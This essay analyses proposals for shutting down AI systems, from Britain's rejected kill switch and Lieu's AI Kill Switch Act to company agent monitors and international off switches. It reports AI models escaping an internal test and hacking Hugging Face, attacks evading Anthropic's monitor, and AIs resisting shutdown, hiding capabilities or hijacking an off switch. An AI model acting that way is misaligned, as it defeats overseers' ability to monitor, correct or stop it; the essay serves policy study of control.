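A government weakens bitcoin just by refusing to accept it, but it may be one of the most eager users of AI. The US military reportedly relied on Claude in a war even after Trump had ordered its removal. A government that wanted to stop every advanced model would have to give up its own or exempt itself. An exemption would keep some data centres running and give other countries a reason to keep theirs.

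China's mining ban moved much of the industry to the United States and Kazakhstan, but China's central government didn't want that business. A country that gave up AI, by contrast, could lose ground economically and militarily to countries that continued. If two rival states would both rather stop together than race, but each fears being the only one to stop, each will continue unless it can check what the other is doing. If each would rather be the only one still running AI than stop together, breaking an agreement to stop must also leave a state worse off than keeping it.

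In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposal for emergency powers to shut down AI systems, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). Labour MP Alex Sobel's amendment to a cybersecurity bill would have let ministers take "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. The powers were meant for catastrophic risks to life, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or other countries built the same thing, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Hale (2026) quotes a blunter version of this argument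 in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*.

This is a good argument about dangers that cross borders, such as an AI that helps someone make a virus. But a national order might well stop an AI that is attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Britain, so the argument is poor in that case.

The UK government declined to support a separate bill against superintelligent AI but was considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). On 19 October it proposed its own amendment to help it investigate AI cybersecurity incidents (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a government clause that would allow inspections and tests of AI companies anywhere in the world. Inspectors might learn of a danger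 early, but Britain would still need another government's help to shut down a model in California.

### Preparing to withdraw a model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave developers a detailed plan for withdrawing a dangerous model. Under this plan, a company could respond short of a full shutdown by blocking some users, limiting how often people used the model, removing a feature or forbidding risky uses.

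In one imagined case, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people then use the model to run agents that try to destabilize a small country. The company restores the limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services and energy firms. In another case, the company has to withdraw the model completely, and it helps customers switch to weaker models or human staff, starting with the most safety-critical.

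Both responses depend on preparation. The company must know which customers would be in danger without the model, agree on substitutes with them, and write contracts that let it withdraw the service. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to get harder as people used models for more sensitive work. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had built much on them. A company that withdraws a model later may lose customers to less cautious rivals, so the plan may need support from regulators. O'Brien and colleagues accepted that the plan would be largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

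Companies have built some ways to stop AI agents. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and staff must pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks the passwords and other credentials an agent needs. These controls work only if someone notices the problem. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time.

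Dependence on AI is easier to prevent than to undo. Hendrycks and colleagues propose keeping AI out of settings where shutting it down would be extremely costly or infeasible, such as critical infrastructure, until its developers show it is safe. This rule would mean giving up real benefits, and regulators would have to decide whether it covered, say, software that only forecasts electricity demand. Infrastructure companies that don't use AI themselves could also come to depend on it through their suppliers.

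A milder approach is to let infrastructure companies use AI if they can manage without it. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend independent backup systems, staff who keep their skills, and tested procedures for switching over. A hospital could, for example, run one ward without AI for a day every month. These preparations cost money all the time for an emergency that may never come, so few companies are likely to make them thoroughly unless the law requires it.

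### Emergency powers

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) with a Republican co-sponsor. The bill would apply to companies that offer AI to others through a hosted service, if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year and developing the AI used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to remain able to stop the model, cut off all users or suspend particular accounts.

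The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it after a serious incident. The bill counts an AI's unintended conduct as an incident if it causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage. It also counts cases where an AI interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides a capability from its monitors or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The department would not need to wait for damage in those last three cases, which avoids the problem that India's central bank had in court.

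The department would also have to consider rules for milder steps, such as slowing the model down, disabling one capability or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. It would have to account for possible disruption to critical infrastructure. California legislators had included a similar concern in Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

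A company that disobeyed a shutdown order could face fines of up to $20 million a day. For the smallest companies covered, that is about 15 times their average daily revenue from AI. For a company with a hundred times as much AI revenue, it is about a seventh of the daily average. That company might decide to pay for a few days while it argued its case.

The bill has several gaps. A company that only publishes weights doesn't offer a hosted service, so it would probably not be covered, although the department could update the definitions each year. The bill also doesn't seem to cover an agency that runs its own copy of a model, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. Shortly before Lieu introduced it, OpenAI models had broken out of an internal test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion would apply to that incident, because the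 bill's definition of one kind of testing requires a controlled environment, and the models had left theirs.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that proposals of this kind leave it dangerously unclear who could order a shutdown, what it would cover and when it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted a pause in AI development. A government might have more public support for stopping AI now than after most people depend on it.

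Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to act before a model has any users. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he called for a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

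Blocking training avoids the problem of dependence because it happens before anyone can rely on the model. But the proposed wait is about as long as the lag Raschka found between closed and open-weight models. If Chinese companies did not wait, American companies could lose much of their lead, although their unreleased models may be further ahead than the ones they sell.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable because large companies can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones. But it doesn't settle whether the plan would reduce risk, since a rule can burden competitors and still stop a dangerous training run. A better test is whether the government would block Anthropic's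 training, and whether the rules would spare companies too small to build dangerous models.

### An international off switch

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a "symmetric international off-switch", which would let countries, including rivals such as the United States and China, rapidly deactivate AI systems everywhere. It is meant for emergencies such as rogue AIs or an immediate risk of extinction. Because everyone's systems would stop together, no country would fall behind by stopping alone. Governments would need to know who is running large AI systems, so cloud companies would have to identify their customers. That information would help with other risks even if nobody used the switch.

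*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a broader off switch, meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop all dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries might control it. It could have several levels, allowing governments to stop only certain activities, or to stop for only a short time. A first version might cover just the United States.

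Their plan for using the off switch starts with the immediate emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developer. Governments would then pause development for months or years while they worked out a lasting arrangement, followed by a long moratorium. Malo Bourgon, who heads MIRI, told Canadian MPs that building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The switch would give governments that option, and MIRI hopes they will use it, since Barnett and Scher believe a halt is the most credible way to avoid human extinction.

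Neither proposal has a finished design. Barnett and Scher list many open questions, including how to balance false alarms against acting too late and how many copies of a model would make an off switch useless. They think the hardest part is getting powerful decision makers to agree. Barnett and colleagues suggest a simpler agreement to stop making advanced AI chips, because rival countries can check for themselves whether a chip factory is running. This agreement would not affect existing chips, so it would do more to slow future systems than to stop current ones.

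States might also hold each other back without an agreement, by threatening to sabotage any rival that came close to building a dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher think this could slow development, but they rate the risk of war as high. Such threats also work only while each side can see what the other is building and can damage it in time.

### Abuse, benefits and past restraint

A government with the power to stop AI can also use that power against a critic, as a California judge found in Anthropic's case, or against a competitor. The June order raised a different concern. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) cites Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the United States has enormous power over leading models but no clear legal standard for using it.

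Lieu's bill would at least set conditions, require a report to Congress and allow an appeal to a federal court. But if a company asked the department to reconsider an order, the department would have five days to answer, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. A government could therefore shut down a service in the last days of an election campaign, even if it later lost in court. Barnett and Scher reply that an international switch with the same rules for everyone is harder to abuse than one country's control over AI. They are probably right, though authoritarian member states would also have a say in how the international switch was used.

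Criminals, or an AI, might also get hold of the switch. Barnett and Scher mention that a misaligned AI might use it to shut down other AI systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that the switch would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. The danger depends on the design. One remote command that stops every hospital's AI would be an attractive target, whereas an order that people at each company must check and carry out is slower but harder to hijack.

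Another objection is that AI is too useful for arms control to be a good model. Barnett and Scher largely accept this. Most technologies that countries have restrained offered modest short-term benefits, while AI will probably be very valuable, economically and militarily, before the point where they think its development has to stop. The same data centres can also do both harmless and dangerous work, so inspectors would have to watch them more closely.

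They still find some encouragement in the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Soviet Union joined the convention, which has no inspectors, but secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years. The Montreal Protocol worked much better, partly because industry could develop substitutes and partly because members restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

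Barnett and colleagues think advanced AI would also have a partial substitute during a halt, because many of the benefits of narrow systems, which are built for particular tasks, would remain available. A hospital could keep software that reads X-rays, for example. It is less clear what would replace a general model that writes a company's software and answers its customers.

Nuclear technology is a closer parallel, because countries wanted the electricity as well as the bomb. International inspectors check civil nuclear sites, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first test. Inspectors can measure how much uranium a plant holds. They could count AI chips in a similar way, but not the copies of a model that anyone can download.
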